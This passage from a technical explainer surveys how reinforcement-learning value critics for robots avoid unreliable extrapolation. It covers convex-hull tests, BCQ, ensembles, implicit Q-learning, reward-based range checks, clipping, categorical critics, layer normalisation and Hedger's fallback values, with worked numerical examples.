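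An exact hull has a different problem, because a new example almost never falls inside the hull of the existing ones in more than about 100 dimensions, according to *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021). The paper cites a theorem about N points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull approaches 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d and 0 if it is smaller. This threshold is about 670,000 points at d = 50 and about 11 trillion at d = 100.

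Real images did worse than the theorem suggests. Balestriero and colleagues passed three standard image collections through a trained network that describes each image with 512 numbers. They then picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random and measured how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images:

| Image collection | Training images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
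|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Balestriero and colleagues argue that how often new points fall inside the hull of the data depends on the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the data. This is their reply to the objection that images have few true dimensions because they vary in only a few meaningful ways, such as position and lighting. Data that vary in only a few ways can still lie on a curved surface, and new points on that surface can fall outside the hull. Points on a circle, for example, vary in only one way, yet no new point on the circle falls inside the hull of the others.

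Since image classifiers work well on these test images, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that knowing an input is outside the hull is little help in judging whether the prediction is good. A robot that applied an exact hull test to its camera images would reject nearly everything, including familiar scenes.

An image's distance from the hull may matter more than whether it falls outside. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every CIFAR-10 test image is outside the training hull but not far from it. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes a practical response, enlarging the hull by a margin. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance measured in a network's learned features.

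In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepts the geometric result but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. He trained image classifiers whose last hidden layer had 128 neurons, then trained a second network to compress the activity of those neurons into a few numbers. Eight numbers, or sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In this compressed space, nearly all test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images.

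Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can create this impression. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight common methods. None of the methods preserved which points were inside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression kept the information the classifier needed, but that does not make the hull a useful test.

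His other result is more useful for a robot. With each image compressed to 16 numbers, about half the test images fell outside the hull, so he could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training image. Distance predicted the classifier's mistakes much better. Images outside the hull but close to a training image were usually classified correctly, while those inside the hull but far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified. The pattern was weaker for one type of classifier that performed poorly.

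Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022) found something similar for value estimates in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*. They trained critics on a simple task of moving along a line, using records with different gaps. Errors were small inside the hull of the data and just beyond its edge, and larger farther away. They also proved, for idealised, very wide networks, that the estimate at a new point cannot differ much from the estimate at the nearest recorded point if the distance is small. The proof doesn't show that either estimate is correct, and if bootstrapping has inflated the value at the recorded point, the new estimate will be inflated too.

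Searching a large record for the nearest point is slow, so Li and colleagues train a network to estimate how far an action is from those recorded in similar states. The learned policy must keep this distance below a limit on average. However, the network learns an average distance to the recorded actions, so the check can again miss gaps between them. Suppose the record shows robots passing an obstacle by steering fully left (−1) or fully right (1), equally often. The average distance is 1 for both of these actions and for driving straight ahead (0), so the check does not distinguish between them.

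A strict limit also has a drawback. When Li and colleagues removed two small areas of data from important routes in a simulated maze, three existing offline methods failed badly despite having plenty of data nearby. Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of strict limits in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*. They let the critic generalise within the convex hull of the data and a margin around it.

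### Proposing only familiar actions

Another approach is to prevent the learner from considering unfamiliar actions in the first place. In BCQ, short for batch-constrained deep Q-learning, Fujimoto and colleagues split the choice of an action into three steps:

1. A generative model, trained on the record, proposes several actions like those previously taken in similar states.
2. A second network adjusts each proposal by at most a set amount, Φ (phi).
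3. The critic picks the adjusted action with the highest value.

The learner uses the same procedure to choose the next action in its bootstrapping targets, so the targets also stay close to the data. BCQ imitates the actions in the data if it uses a single proposal and no adjustment, but with very many proposals and a large Φ it becomes ordinary Q-learning and no longer keeps its choices close to the data.

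Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in tasks with a finite number of states and no randomness, limiting Q-learning to recorded actions eliminates extrapolation error. From any recorded state, the resulting policy does at least as well as the policy that collected the data.

The guarantee does not hold for the neural version, because the generative model is a fitted function. In a state unlike any in the record, it still outputs actions, without any guarantee that they resemble what anyone would have done there. Limiting the actions also does not ensure that they lead to familiar states. Fujimoto and colleagues address this by training two critics and using the lower estimate in the targets, which reduces the predicted value of unfamiliar states.

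### Disagreement within an ensemble

Two critics form a simple *ensemble*, a group of models trained for the same job. Their estimates are similar where data are plentiful, because every model is trained to fit those data, but can differ elsewhere. The size of the disagreement is a measure of uncertainty.

In the earlier corridor example, the straight line and the quadratic differ by only 0.05 at 10 steps from the reward, which is within their data. They differ by 1.6 at 70 steps and by more than 16 at 200 steps. A robot could therefore detect the problem from the size of this difference, without storing any examples or choosing a measure of distance.

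Agreement between models does not show that they are right. Two quadratics fitted to the same data would both predict about 8.25 at 200 steps, where the true value is 1.34. Critics with the same design, data and bootstrapping targets can share errors in the same way.

*OVOGO* (2026) keeps ten separate value estimates when it scores a robot's possible actions. The estimates come from several small critics built on the same pretrained image and language networks, which stay fixed during training. If the image network fails to register something new in a scene, such as a transparent object, all ten estimates can fail to account for it.

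### Learning without querying unseen actions

Implicit Q-learning (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*) does not need to check during training that the data support a prediction, because it never uses the value of an action missing from the recorded data.

SARSA can do this too, but from a fixed record it learns only the value of the average recorded behaviour. Kostrikov and colleagues wanted the learner to estimate the value of the best recorded behaviour, so they changed how it averages.

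An ordinary average is the number m that minimises the squared errors. An *expectile* is a lopsided version, which gives errors a weight of τ (tau) when the data are above m and 1 − τ when they are below it. Suppose the record contains two actions from a state, equally often, with values of 0 and 10. The expectile is where the weighted pulls balance:

τ(10 − m) = (1 − τ)m, so m = 10τ

At τ = 0.5, the expectile is the ordinary average, 5. At τ = 0.9 it is 9, and as τ approaches 1, it approaches the value of the better action. The learner fits a network, V(s), to this expectile and uses the network in the critic's target, r + γV(s′). The critic uses ordinary squared errors, which average over luck in the outcomes, so that a bad action that once had a lucky result doesn't look like a good one.

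A high τ is necessary when good actions are rare. If only one recorded action in ten has a value of 10 and the rest have 0, the expectile at τ = 0.9 is only 5. But a high τ gives more weight to estimates that happen to be too high. In tests of different settings, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high τ lowered the method's total return by 16.2 per cent.

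Training on recorded actions also does not make the critic reliable for other actions. Kostrikov and colleagues train their final policy to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those whose predicted value is above average for their state. This keeps the policy near the data without an explicit limit. Using the trained critic to score new actions would again require it to extrapolate beyond the data.

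### Critics that rank or adjust a pretrained policy's actions

Many robots in 2026 start with a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. It learns mainly by imitating demonstrations, so the movements it proposes tend to resemble what people have done in similar scenes. A critic can choose among these proposals or adjust them slightly. This method is similar to BCQ but uses a much larger generative model.

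Three systems report results on physical robots:

| System | What the critic does | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeQ | Picks one of eight proposals | 35.4% | 66.7% |
| Real-Time EXPO-FT | Picks among proposals and small edits of them | 42% | 97% |
| Guided Action Flow | Nudges a proposal as the policy generates it | 60.0% | 82.5% |

The percentages come from different tasks and different starting policies, so they do not show which system is best.

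Singh and colleagues tested SeeQ on four tasks for two-armed robots. Success at hanging up a shirt rose from 10 of 24 attempts to 22. Success at taking apart toy bricks, with only 97 demonstrations, rose from 5 to 10. The critic learns the same way it acts, with each training target using the best of eight actions proposed by the policy. When Singh and colleagues used the recorded next action instead, the robot hung up the shirt in only 13 of 24 attempts, compared with 22.

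The critic only has to put the candidates in the right order, so overestimating all eight by the same amount does not change the choice. Unequal errors can change it, and eight candidates are enough for a large maximisation bias. When all eight actions are equally good, Thrun and Schwartz's formula gives an average overestimate of 7/9 of the largest possible error. Using familiar actions reduces this bias by making the individual errors smaller.

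A poor critic may not improve on the policy alone. When its critic had no prior training on robot data, SeeQ scored 8 of 24 on the shirt task, against 10 for the policy alone. That difference could be chance, but the critic did not help. Singh and colleagues note that the critic is limited by the quality and variety of the policy's proposals, since it cannot pick a good action that the policy never suggests.

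*Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) presents Real-Time EXPO-FT, which gives the critic a little more freedom. A small, fast network uses the latest camera images to make a limited edit to each proposal, and the critic chooses among the edited and unedited versions. The robot also learns online, which helps to correct overestimates. It had at most ten minutes of practice on each of four tasks, which included balancing a ball on a plate and picking a block off a turntable.

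Part of the improvement came from faster reactions. An earlier version, modified to plan its next movements while still carrying out the current ones, averaged 25 successes in 30, against 29 for the full system. A method that used demonstrations but no pretrained policy averaged 4.5 successes. It also differed from the full system in other ways, so the gap does not measure the benefit of familiar proposals alone.

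In Guided Action Flow, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) leave the pretrained policy unchanged and train a small critic with implicit Q-learning on 40 attempts per task. The policy builds each sequence of movements from random noise in ten steps. At every step, the program shifts the sequence slightly in the direction that most increases the critic's estimate. It therefore uses the critic to evaluate actions outside the recorded attempts, which implicit Q-learning never does during training.

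On three tasks, the typical correction was only 3 to 5 per cent of the distance between two proposals the policy might make for the same scene. Even corrections this small can do harm, so the quality of the critic still matters when the robot stays close to familiar actions. When Yang and colleagues used random directions with the same strength, success was 13.3 percentage points lower than with the unguided policy. With a critic that had no camera input, success on two tasks was 21.3 points lower.

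Other systems first predict the outcome of each proposal. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) generates future camera images for each one and uses a pretrained model to score their progress towards the goal. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) generates a final image for each and uses a vision-language model to compare them. The data must also support the predicted images, because a video model can produce a convincing picture of an outcome that would not happen.

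None of these methods of choosing an action tests whether the scene is familiar. Yang and colleagues changed the lighting or added a distracting object on three of their tasks. Success fell from 76.7 to 49.2 per cent with the critic, and from 58.3 to 34.2 per cent without it. The critic still helped, but the robot kept acting in scenes where it failed about half the time. The design included a gate that could reduce the critic's influence when it was uncertain, but Yang and colleagues switched the gate off. A critic that only ranks proposals always selects one, even if they are all bad. Hedger can instead reject a query when its data don't support a prediction.

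## Bounding predictions by the rewards observed

A prediction can pass Hedger's hull test and still be impossible. If the largest reward in a task is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, no action can be worth 50, however many examples surround the query. Hedger also applies a *range check*, which compares each prediction with the highest and lowest values that the observed rewards allow. The check does not use distances between examples, so it works as well for a critic that takes camera images as input as for one that takes four variables.

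### Deriving the limits

Let r_max be the largest reward. The return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … is highest when every reward equals r_max, which gives r_max × (1 + γ + γ² + …). If S stands for the sum in brackets, then S = 1 + γS, because everything after the first term is the same sum multiplied by γ. Solving for S gives 1/(1 − γ). The same argument with the smallest reward, r_min, gives the lower limit:

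r_min / (1 − γ) ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ r_max / (1 − γ)

On Smart and Kaelbling's obstacle course, where rewards range from −1 to 1 and γ is 0.9, every value must lie between −10 and 10. In the corridor, where rewards are 0 or 10 and γ is 0.99, the limits are 0 and 1,000.

Smart's program records the largest and smallest rewards observed so far and updates the limits on predicted values after every step. The range check comes last, after the hull test and the regression. If the predicted value is outside the limits, the program discards it and returns the fallback value.

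A limit on the length of a run lowers the ceiling. If a run contains at most N rewards and r_max is positive, the highest possible return is

r_max × (1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ)

For N = 200, r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is about 86.6 instead of 100. (Smart's thesis prints a plus sign in place of the first minus, which would give about 113, more than an endless run could earn.)

How much this helps depends on the discount factor. The table shows the ceiling for a largest reward of 1:

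| Discount factor | Endless run | At most 200 rewards | A single reward, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 86.6 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 181 | 1 |

Leaving out rewards more than 200 steps away barely changes the discounted total at a discount factor of γ = 0.9, but removes most of it at γ = 0.999.

### Wrong values that pass

The corridor's ceiling of 1,000 is calculated as if the robot could earn 10 at every step. But it earns 10 only once, at the far end, so no true value exceeds 10. The largest and smallest rewards do not show how often a reward can occur, so the designer has to specify this.

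Three of the wrong estimates from the earlier corridor examples show how much the tighter ceiling helps:

| Source of the estimate | Estimate | True value | Limits 0 to 1,000 | Limits 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 200 steps from the reward | −8.21 | 1.34 | Fails | Fails |
| Accumulated maximisation bias, 70 steps | 46 | 4.95 | Passes | Fails |
| Quadratic, 200 steps | 8.25 | 1.34 | Passes | Passes |

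The quadratic's prediction of 8.25 is a correct value elsewhere in the corridor, so no single pair of limits can exclude it, but an upper limit that varied with position could. If the robot needs at least 200 steps to reach the reward from some point, the value there cannot exceed 10 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or 1.34. Calculating that limit requires knowing the robot's top speed and the corridor's layout, which a learner without a model does not know.

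The range check is strictest when every reward is zero, because both limits are then zero. This is true of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, where the check rejects the first wrong estimate, long before the weight reaches 926.

### Correct values that fail

The formula can also exclude correct values when runs end. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 at every step until it finishes. At γ = 0.99, the formula puts both limits at −100. But the true value one step from the finish is −1, because the run ends after that step. Counting the end of a run as an endless series of zero rewards fixes this, because the largest reward is then 0 and the limits become −100 and 0.

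Smart warns of another trap, which involves the fallback value. Suppose a task never ends, every reward is exactly 1, γ is 0.99 and the fallback value is 0. Every true value is 100, and so is the lower limit. A learner with a learning rate of 0.2 has to approach 100 gradually, and this is what happens:

1. With no data, the learner uses the fallback value of 0 for both the current action and the next one.
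2. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, so the new estimate is 0.2.
3. On the next visit, the range check rejects 0.2 because it is below 100, and puts 0 in its place.
4. The update starts again from 0 and produces 0.2 again.

The estimate never gets past 0.2, however long the robot practises. Smart requires the fallback value to lie within the limits. He designed the check for tasks where the fallback value and most rewards are 0, which satisfies this rule automatically.

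The limits also do not reflect harms that the robot has not yet experienced. Suppose a robot on the obstacle course has reached the goal several times without hitting anything. Its smallest reward so far is 0, so its lower limit is 0. The check would accept an estimate of 0.8 for driving straight at an obstacle and reject a correct estimate of −1. After the first collision, the lower limit drops to −10. A designer who knows the reward formula can supply the limits in advance, as Smart allows, so that the check accepts negative values from the start, but this does not show the robot which actions should have them.

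### Clipping and replacing

A program that finds an impossible value can *clip* it, moving it to the nearest limit, or *replace* it with a fallback value, as Hedger does. Suppose a robot has three possible actions, the ceiling is 10 and the fallback value is 0:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.3 | 0.5 | 40 | C |
| After clipping | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | C |
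| After replacing | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | B |

Clipping makes the wild prediction smaller, but the robot still selects the action with that prediction. Replacing the prediction leads the robot to choose action B instead. The choice of method also changes the bootstrapped target for the previous state, which, with no immediate reward and γ = 0.99, is 39.6 without a check, 9.9 with clipping and about 0.5 with replacement.

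Clipping is better when the error is small. If the true value is 9.9 and the prediction is 10.1, clipping the prediction to 10 leaves an error of 0.1, whereas replacing it with 0 discards a nearly correct estimate of an excellent action. Replacement suits a learner that treats an impossible value as a sign that the whole prediction is unreliable. It also needs a sensible fallback value, since a fallback of 0 would make action C look best if A and B had negative values.

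An actor network learns by following the slope of the critic's estimates, but a clipped estimate is flat above the ceiling, so the actor has no slope to follow there. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) therefore clips the estimates used in the critic's targets but not those used to train the actor. Its clipping limits are moving averages updated during training.

The best result in a record of past runs can also serve as a ceiling. *B3C* (2025), a method for training several cooperating agents offline, clips the next state's value at the highest return in its data:

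target = r + γ × min(Q(s′, a′), R*)

Here R* is the highest recorded return. The paper uses this instead of the average because the learned policy should do better than the average recorded run. The ceiling is often much lower than r_max/(1 − γ), but it isn't a true upper limit. A policy that combines the best parts of several runs could earn more than any of them, and the ceiling might then clip its correct values.

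### Limits inside neural critics

The well-known robot learning method in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) already included target clipping. A simulated arm learned to push, slide and pick up objects. The method relabels a failed attempt as a successful attempt to put the object wherever it ended up, so the learner gets useful rewards even from failures. The reward is −1 while the object is away from its target position and 0 once it is there. With γ = 0.98, the program clips every critic target to the limits of −50 and 0. It also discounts the last step of a run like any other, as if the run continued, so the formula for an endless run applies even though the runs are short.

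Clipping at 0 removes impossible targets, but 0 is also the value of a finished task. An action with a large overestimate can therefore still be rated as highly as finishing the task.

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) built the limits into the network by passing the critic's output through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into a fixed range, here −H to 0. H was generally between 20 and 30 for simulated robots with two levels of control. The upper limit is 0 because no reward in the method is positive. The paper suggests that the lower limit makes learning easier, since the critic does not need precise values for the many actions that are far from the goal.

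Unlike clipping, which makes all estimates above the ceiling equal, a sigmoid keeps them in order. However, it makes the differences tiny near the ends of the range. With a range of 0 to 1, raw outputs of 5 and 10 become 0.993 and 0.99995. A sigmoid also shares clipping's main weakness, because an action whose value is greatly overestimated still ranks at the top.

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) applied this design to physical robots. Seven arms learned to pick objects out of a bin, using about 580,000 recorded grasps collected over some 800 robot hours. A successful grasp earned 1 and a failed one 0, so every return was between 0 and 1, the same range as the critic's sigmoid. This range also let the team train with *cross-entropy*, a measure of error for predicted probabilities, which they found more stable than squared error.

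They then added a penalty of 0.05 for each step before the last, to encourage faster grasping. This made negative returns possible, which the sigmoid cannot output. With γ = 0.9, for example, an attempt that fails after all 20 allowed steps has a true return of about −0.43. Kalashnikov and colleagues acknowledged that targets could in principle leave the sigmoid's range but found that they did not in practice. No target could have fallen more than 0.05 below zero, because each adds at most one penalty to a network output that is never negative. In tests with a simplified camera-only version, the penalty raised success from 53 to 63 per cent.

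The same project shows how much errors within the range can reduce performance. Kalashnikov and colleagues kept two older copies of the critic and calculated targets from the lower of their two estimates. Taking the lower estimate raised grasp success on the physical robots from 63 to 81 per cent. Outputs were between 0 and 1 with or without this change, so the improvement came from reducing errors that a range check would not have detected.

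### Using the ceiling to detect divergence

A range check can also measure how often learning goes wrong, without correcting anything. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) used one on neural networks that learned to play 57 Atari games. Their program limited each reward to between −1 and 1, and γ was 0.99, so no true value could be above 100 or below −100. They called estimates outside that range *soft divergence*. They tested 336 combinations of settings on every game, three times each.

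Plain Q-learning diverged in this sense in 61 per cent of runs. Estimates frequently rose above a million, but none grew without limit, and most later fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern by adding a second adjustable number to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example. The estimates in the modified example grew rapidly, then settled at the correct value of zero.

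Several changes to the algorithm affected how often estimates passed the limit:

- *Less bootstrapping*: When Q-learning bootstrapped after every step, 94 per cent of runs diverged. When it used ten actual rewards before bootstrapping, 21 per cent did.
- *Separate networks*: Double Q-learning chooses the best next action with one network and estimates its value with an older copy. This reduced the rate to about 10 per cent.
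- *Larger networks*: The rate for Q-learning rose from 53 per cent with the smallest network to 67 per cent with the largest. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected the opposite, and the larger networks still played better.

Runs with impossible values usually scored worse, but some Q-learning runs with estimates of around 1,000 still played reasonably well, probably because the estimates were in roughly the right order. Clipping those estimates at 100, or replacing them all with one fallback value, would have made the actions tie. A failed range check shows that the estimates are wrong, but the robot's choice of action may still be good.

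Van Hasselt and colleagues also point out that attainable values are typically far below 100. Their counts therefore leave out any run whose estimates were too high but still within the limit.

### Critics with a fixed set of possible values

Many newer critics have limits because of the way they represent a value. A *categorical critic* divides the range from v_min to v_max into bins and assigns a probability to each. As *Start Classifying* (2026) defines it, the estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities:

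estimate = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + pₘzₘ

Here zᵢ is the centre of bin i and pᵢ is its probability. Suppose a corridor critic covers 0 to 10 with five bins, centred on 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. If it gives the middle three bins probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the estimate is 5. The estimate is a weighted average of the bin centres, so it stays between 1 and 9 even when the input is nonsensical.

To train the critic, the program also turns each target into probabilities. It can put all the probability in the bin that contains the target, or use HL-Gauss, which spreads the probability over nearby bins with a bell curve. Cross-entropy then measures how far the critic's probabilities are from the target's. The HL-Gauss spread is used only for training and does not describe how much the robot's results vary from run to run.

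The designer still has to choose the range. *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes what goes wrong when it is too narrow or too wide. A range that is too narrow cuts off part of the bell curve and shifts its average. For example, a ceiling of 10 removes the upper half of a bell curve centred on 10. If the curve's standard deviation is 0.5, the average of the remaining half is only about 9.6, so the critic learns a value that is too low.

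If the range is too wide, each bin covers too many values. With 50 bins and the corridor's general limits of 0 and 1,000, each bin is 20 wide, and every true value falls in the lowest one. A loose ceiling in Hedger only lets more errors pass, but in a categorical critic it also makes correct values harder to tell apart.

Chang and colleagues' program learns the limits during training, making the range as narrow as it can while still covering nearly all of each target's bell curve. On simulated control tasks, this matched a fixed range in most cases and did better in several, especially with humanoid robots. They found that no single fixed range was best for every policy the learner went through during training.

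However, a range that adapts to the targets is no longer a check on them, because it can widen to include targets inflated by bootstrapping. Limits based on the rewards do not change when bootstrapping inflates the targets.

### The π*0.6 critic

π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) used a categorical critic in RECAP, the system that trained robots to make espresso and fold laundry. The critic takes camera images and a written instruction and predicts how many steps remain until the task is complete.

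The reward is −1 for every step before the last, 0 for finishing successfully and a large penalty for failing, which gives failed attempts low values. There is no discounting (γ = 1), so the return at any moment in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining. The formula r_min/(1 − γ) would then divide by zero, so the limits have to come from the length of the task. Amin and colleagues divide each value by the length of the longest attempt at that task, which puts it between −1 and 0. If the longest attempt takes 1,000 steps, a robot with 300 steps to go has a value of −0.3.

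The critic has 201 bins. If they are evenly spaced from −1 to 0, neighbouring bins are 0.005 apart, or one second in a task whose longest attempt takes 200 seconds. Dividing by the length of the task lets one critic cover short and long tasks with the same bins, but −0.3 then stands for a different amount of time in each task.

Training uses only completed attempts. For each recorded moment, the program calculates the actual return from then to the end of the attempt and trains the critic to give a high probability to the bin containing that return. Similar moments can lead to different results, so the probabilities reflect how much outcomes vary. The critic does not bootstrap or search for the best next action, which are two of the three steps that produce very large errors. Extrapolation by the fitted function, the third step, can still cause them.

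RECAP also limits extrapolation by using the critic mainly to grade recorded actions. It compares the value before a stretch of movement with the value afterwards, adding the rewards in between. Suppose the value of a 1,000-step task rises from −0.30 to −0.24 over 50 steps. Those steps cost 0.05, so the result is

−0.05 − 0.24 + 0.30 = 0.01

This result is called the *advantage*, and it is positive here because the robot made slightly more progress than the critic had predicted. RECAP labels each recorded action as good or bad by comparing its advantage with a threshold for the task, and always labels human corrections as good. The policy trains on all the actions and their labels, and the robot then runs it with the label set to "good". Unlike SeeQ's critic, RECAP's never has to choose the best of several untried movements.

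Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a critic trained with off-policy Q-learning could in theory do better than theirs. Their critic learns how well the recorded mixture of people and earlier policies performs, which may be well below the best possible. If half the attempts from some point take another 100 steps and half take 300, the critic predicts 200, even though the robot could learn to finish in 100. They chose this critic because they found it "simple and highly reliable" and because it still allowed large improvements over imitation. They leave off-policy critics to future work.

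A prediction can fall within this range and still be inaccurate. If a critic predicts −0.1 when a robot is about to drop the coffee, the prediction is well within the limits but far from the correct value. Amin and colleagues show examples in which the value drops when the robot makes a mistake, including during an unsuccessful attempt. The critic can therefore recognise some failures, but these examples don't establish how often it misses them.

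### Layer normalisation

Some networks limit their value estimates without using the rewards. Most critics, however, use units called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) explains that networks of these units extrapolate in straight lines. An estimate that slopes upward can therefore grow without limit as inputs move farther from the data.

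*Layer normalisation* prevents this by rescaling the activity inside the network so that its overall size is the same for every input. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, showed how this limits a critic. The final estimate is a weighted sum of the last layer's activities. If w is the list of weights and the activities form a vector of length 1 at most, then

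|Q(s, a)| ≤ length of w

With weights of 3 and 4, for example, the length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so no state or action can have an estimate above 5. Standard layer normalisation gives the activities of a layer with d units a length of about √d rather than 1. With 256 units, the limit is therefore about 16 times higher, but it is still the same for every input.

Ball and colleagues illustrated the effect by training two small networks, one with layer normalisation and one without, to predict the distance of points on a circle from the centre. Outside the circle, the predictions kept growing without layer normalisation but levelled off with it.

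The limit that layer normalisation places on value estimates depends on the weights, which change during training. If bootstrapping raises the targets, the learner can increase the weights to match them, which also raises the limit. The formula doesn't include the largest reward or γ, so in a task where no return can exceed 1, weights of 3 and 4 would still allow an estimate of 5. Layer normalisation does prevent a sudden jump to an enormous value at an unfamiliar point, which is often how divergence starts.

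Ball and colleagues used layer normalisation in RLPD, a method that learns online while drawing half of each training batch from earlier data. Layer normalisation stopped the critic's values from diverging on complex simulated tasks and improved performance. They preferred it to methods that keep the policy near the data because their robot could still explore unfamiliar actions and discover that some were good.

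*WOMBET* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) combines layer normalisation with an ensemble, using the lowest of several critics' estimates in each target. Like QT-Opt's pair of critics, the ensemble reduces overestimates that fall within the limit.

### Lower limits from completed runs

A completed run gives a much tighter limit on a value than individual rewards do. If a robot has driven from the start of the corridor to the end in 80 steps, the start must be worth at least 10 × 0.99⁸⁰, or about 4.48. It is worth more if there is a shorter route. An estimate of 3 would therefore fail this check, even though it would pass the general range check.

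*Fill in the Blanks* (Basiri Azad and Boedecker, 2025) uses such limits to set a learner's initial value estimates. It takes a few successful demonstrations of a task with a single reward of 1 at the end. A state k steps before the reward then has an observed return of γᵏ, which becomes the initial estimate for the action demonstrated in that state. The demonstrations do not have to be good, because a slow success still gives a valid lower limit, though a faster one gives a limit closer to the true value.

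When γ is low, this limit is almost zero for states far from the reward. Basiri Azad and Boedecker point out that such a small value can be hard to distinguish from the random outputs of an untrained network.

Basiri Azad and Boedecker tested the method on two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged runner move, which they describe as relatively simple. Their neural version uses a categorical critic, which suits tasks with a single final reward because the designer knows the highest possible value in advance. With ten demonstrations, it learned both tasks from sparse rewards, while a standard actor-critic method without demonstrations failed. One demonstration was enough to solve both tasks, but more made learning faster. The comparison does not show how much the categorical critic contributed.

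The learner does not enforce the lower limits permanently. Most early attempts earn nothing, so training on them pulls the estimates towards zero, and the network can lose what it learned from the demonstrations. To prevent this, the program stores the demonstrations separately and continues to train on their full returns alongside the new data. Cal-QL, another method for learners that start from recorded data, uses returns as a lower limit on its pessimistic estimates.

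Random outcomes weaken the argument for using an observed return as a lower limit. If a grasp succeeds one time in ten, a lucky attempt has a return of 1 while the true value may be only 0.1, so treating that return as a minimum would overestimate the value. The average return is a safer minimum, because the best policy does at least as well on average as the policy that made the attempts, but the average is uncertain when there are few attempts.

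## What the robot assumes when a prediction is rejected

When the robot rejects the predicted value of an action, it still needs a fallback value for that action. It has to compare the action with its alternatives, and the update for the previous state uses the highest value among them all. The fallback value therefore affects both what the robot does next and what it learns.

Suppose each run earns 1 for reaching a goal or −1 for hitting an obstacle, so every true value is between −1 and 1. The robot can choose a familiar action worth 0.5 or an unknown action whose prediction the learner has rejected. The recorded examples nearest to the unknown action have an average value of 0.6.

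| Fallback | Value used for the unknown action | Greedy choice | If the unknown action is really worth 0.9 | If it is really worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant of 0 | 0 | Familiar | Misses it | Avoids a collision |
| Local weighted average | 0.6 | Unknown | Finds it | Collides |
| Highest possible value | 1 | Unknown | Finds it | Collides |
| Lowest possible value | −1 | Familiar | Misses it | Avoids a collision |

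The constant and the lowest value lead to the same choice here. But if the familiar action were worth −0.3, the robot would try the unknown action with the constant fallback of 0 and avoid it with the lowest-value fallback of −1.

Whether 0 is a cautious fallback depends on the reward formula. It is the lowest possible value in the corridor, where rewards are 0 or 10, but the highest in a task where every step gives a reward of −1.

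When a fallback value is too high, experience tends to correct it, because the robot tries the action and sees the result. A value that is too low can last indefinitely, since the robot may never try the action. Smart noticed this asymmetry in a technique for entering rewards by hand before learning starts.

### Hedger's prediction procedure

Hedger runs its checks in a fixed order:

1. Join the state and the action into one query.
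2. Collect the k nearest stored examples, ignoring any whose weight is below the minimum κ. If there are fewer than k, return the fallback value.
3. Test whether the query is inside the hull of those examples. If not, return the fallback value.
4. Fit the weighted surface and read its value at the query.
5. Compare this value with the limits set by the rewards. If it is outside them, return the fallback value.
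6. Otherwise, return the prediction.

The equations in step 4 can be numerically unstable, for example when the neighbours nearly line up. Smart's program then adds a small number to the diagonal of the matrix, starting at 10⁻¹⁰ and multiplying by ten until it can solve the equations. This keeps the resulting bias small.

Suppose the state is fixed and only the turning speed varies. The learner has three examples, with values of 0.4 at speed 0, 0.5 at speed 0.2 and 0.7 at speed 0.4. It uses k = 3, a bandwidth of 0.2, κ = 0.01 and a fallback value of 0.

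For a query at 0.3, the three weights are 0.11, 0.78 and 0.78, so all the examples count. The hull score is 0.46, below the limit of 0.83. The fitted line gives 0.60, which is within the reward limits, so Hedger returns it. Two faster turns get a different answer:

| Turning speed | Result of the checks | Value returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Passes all of them | 0.60 |
| 0.42 | Fails the hull test | 0 |
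| 0.5 | Has too few neighbours | 0 |

The fitted line would have given a value of about 0.72 at a speed of 0.42, but the value instead drops from 0.70 at the last example to 0 just beyond it. The greedy action is therefore to turn at 0.4. The robot never chooses a faster turn based on predicted value, even though the data suggest that faster is better.

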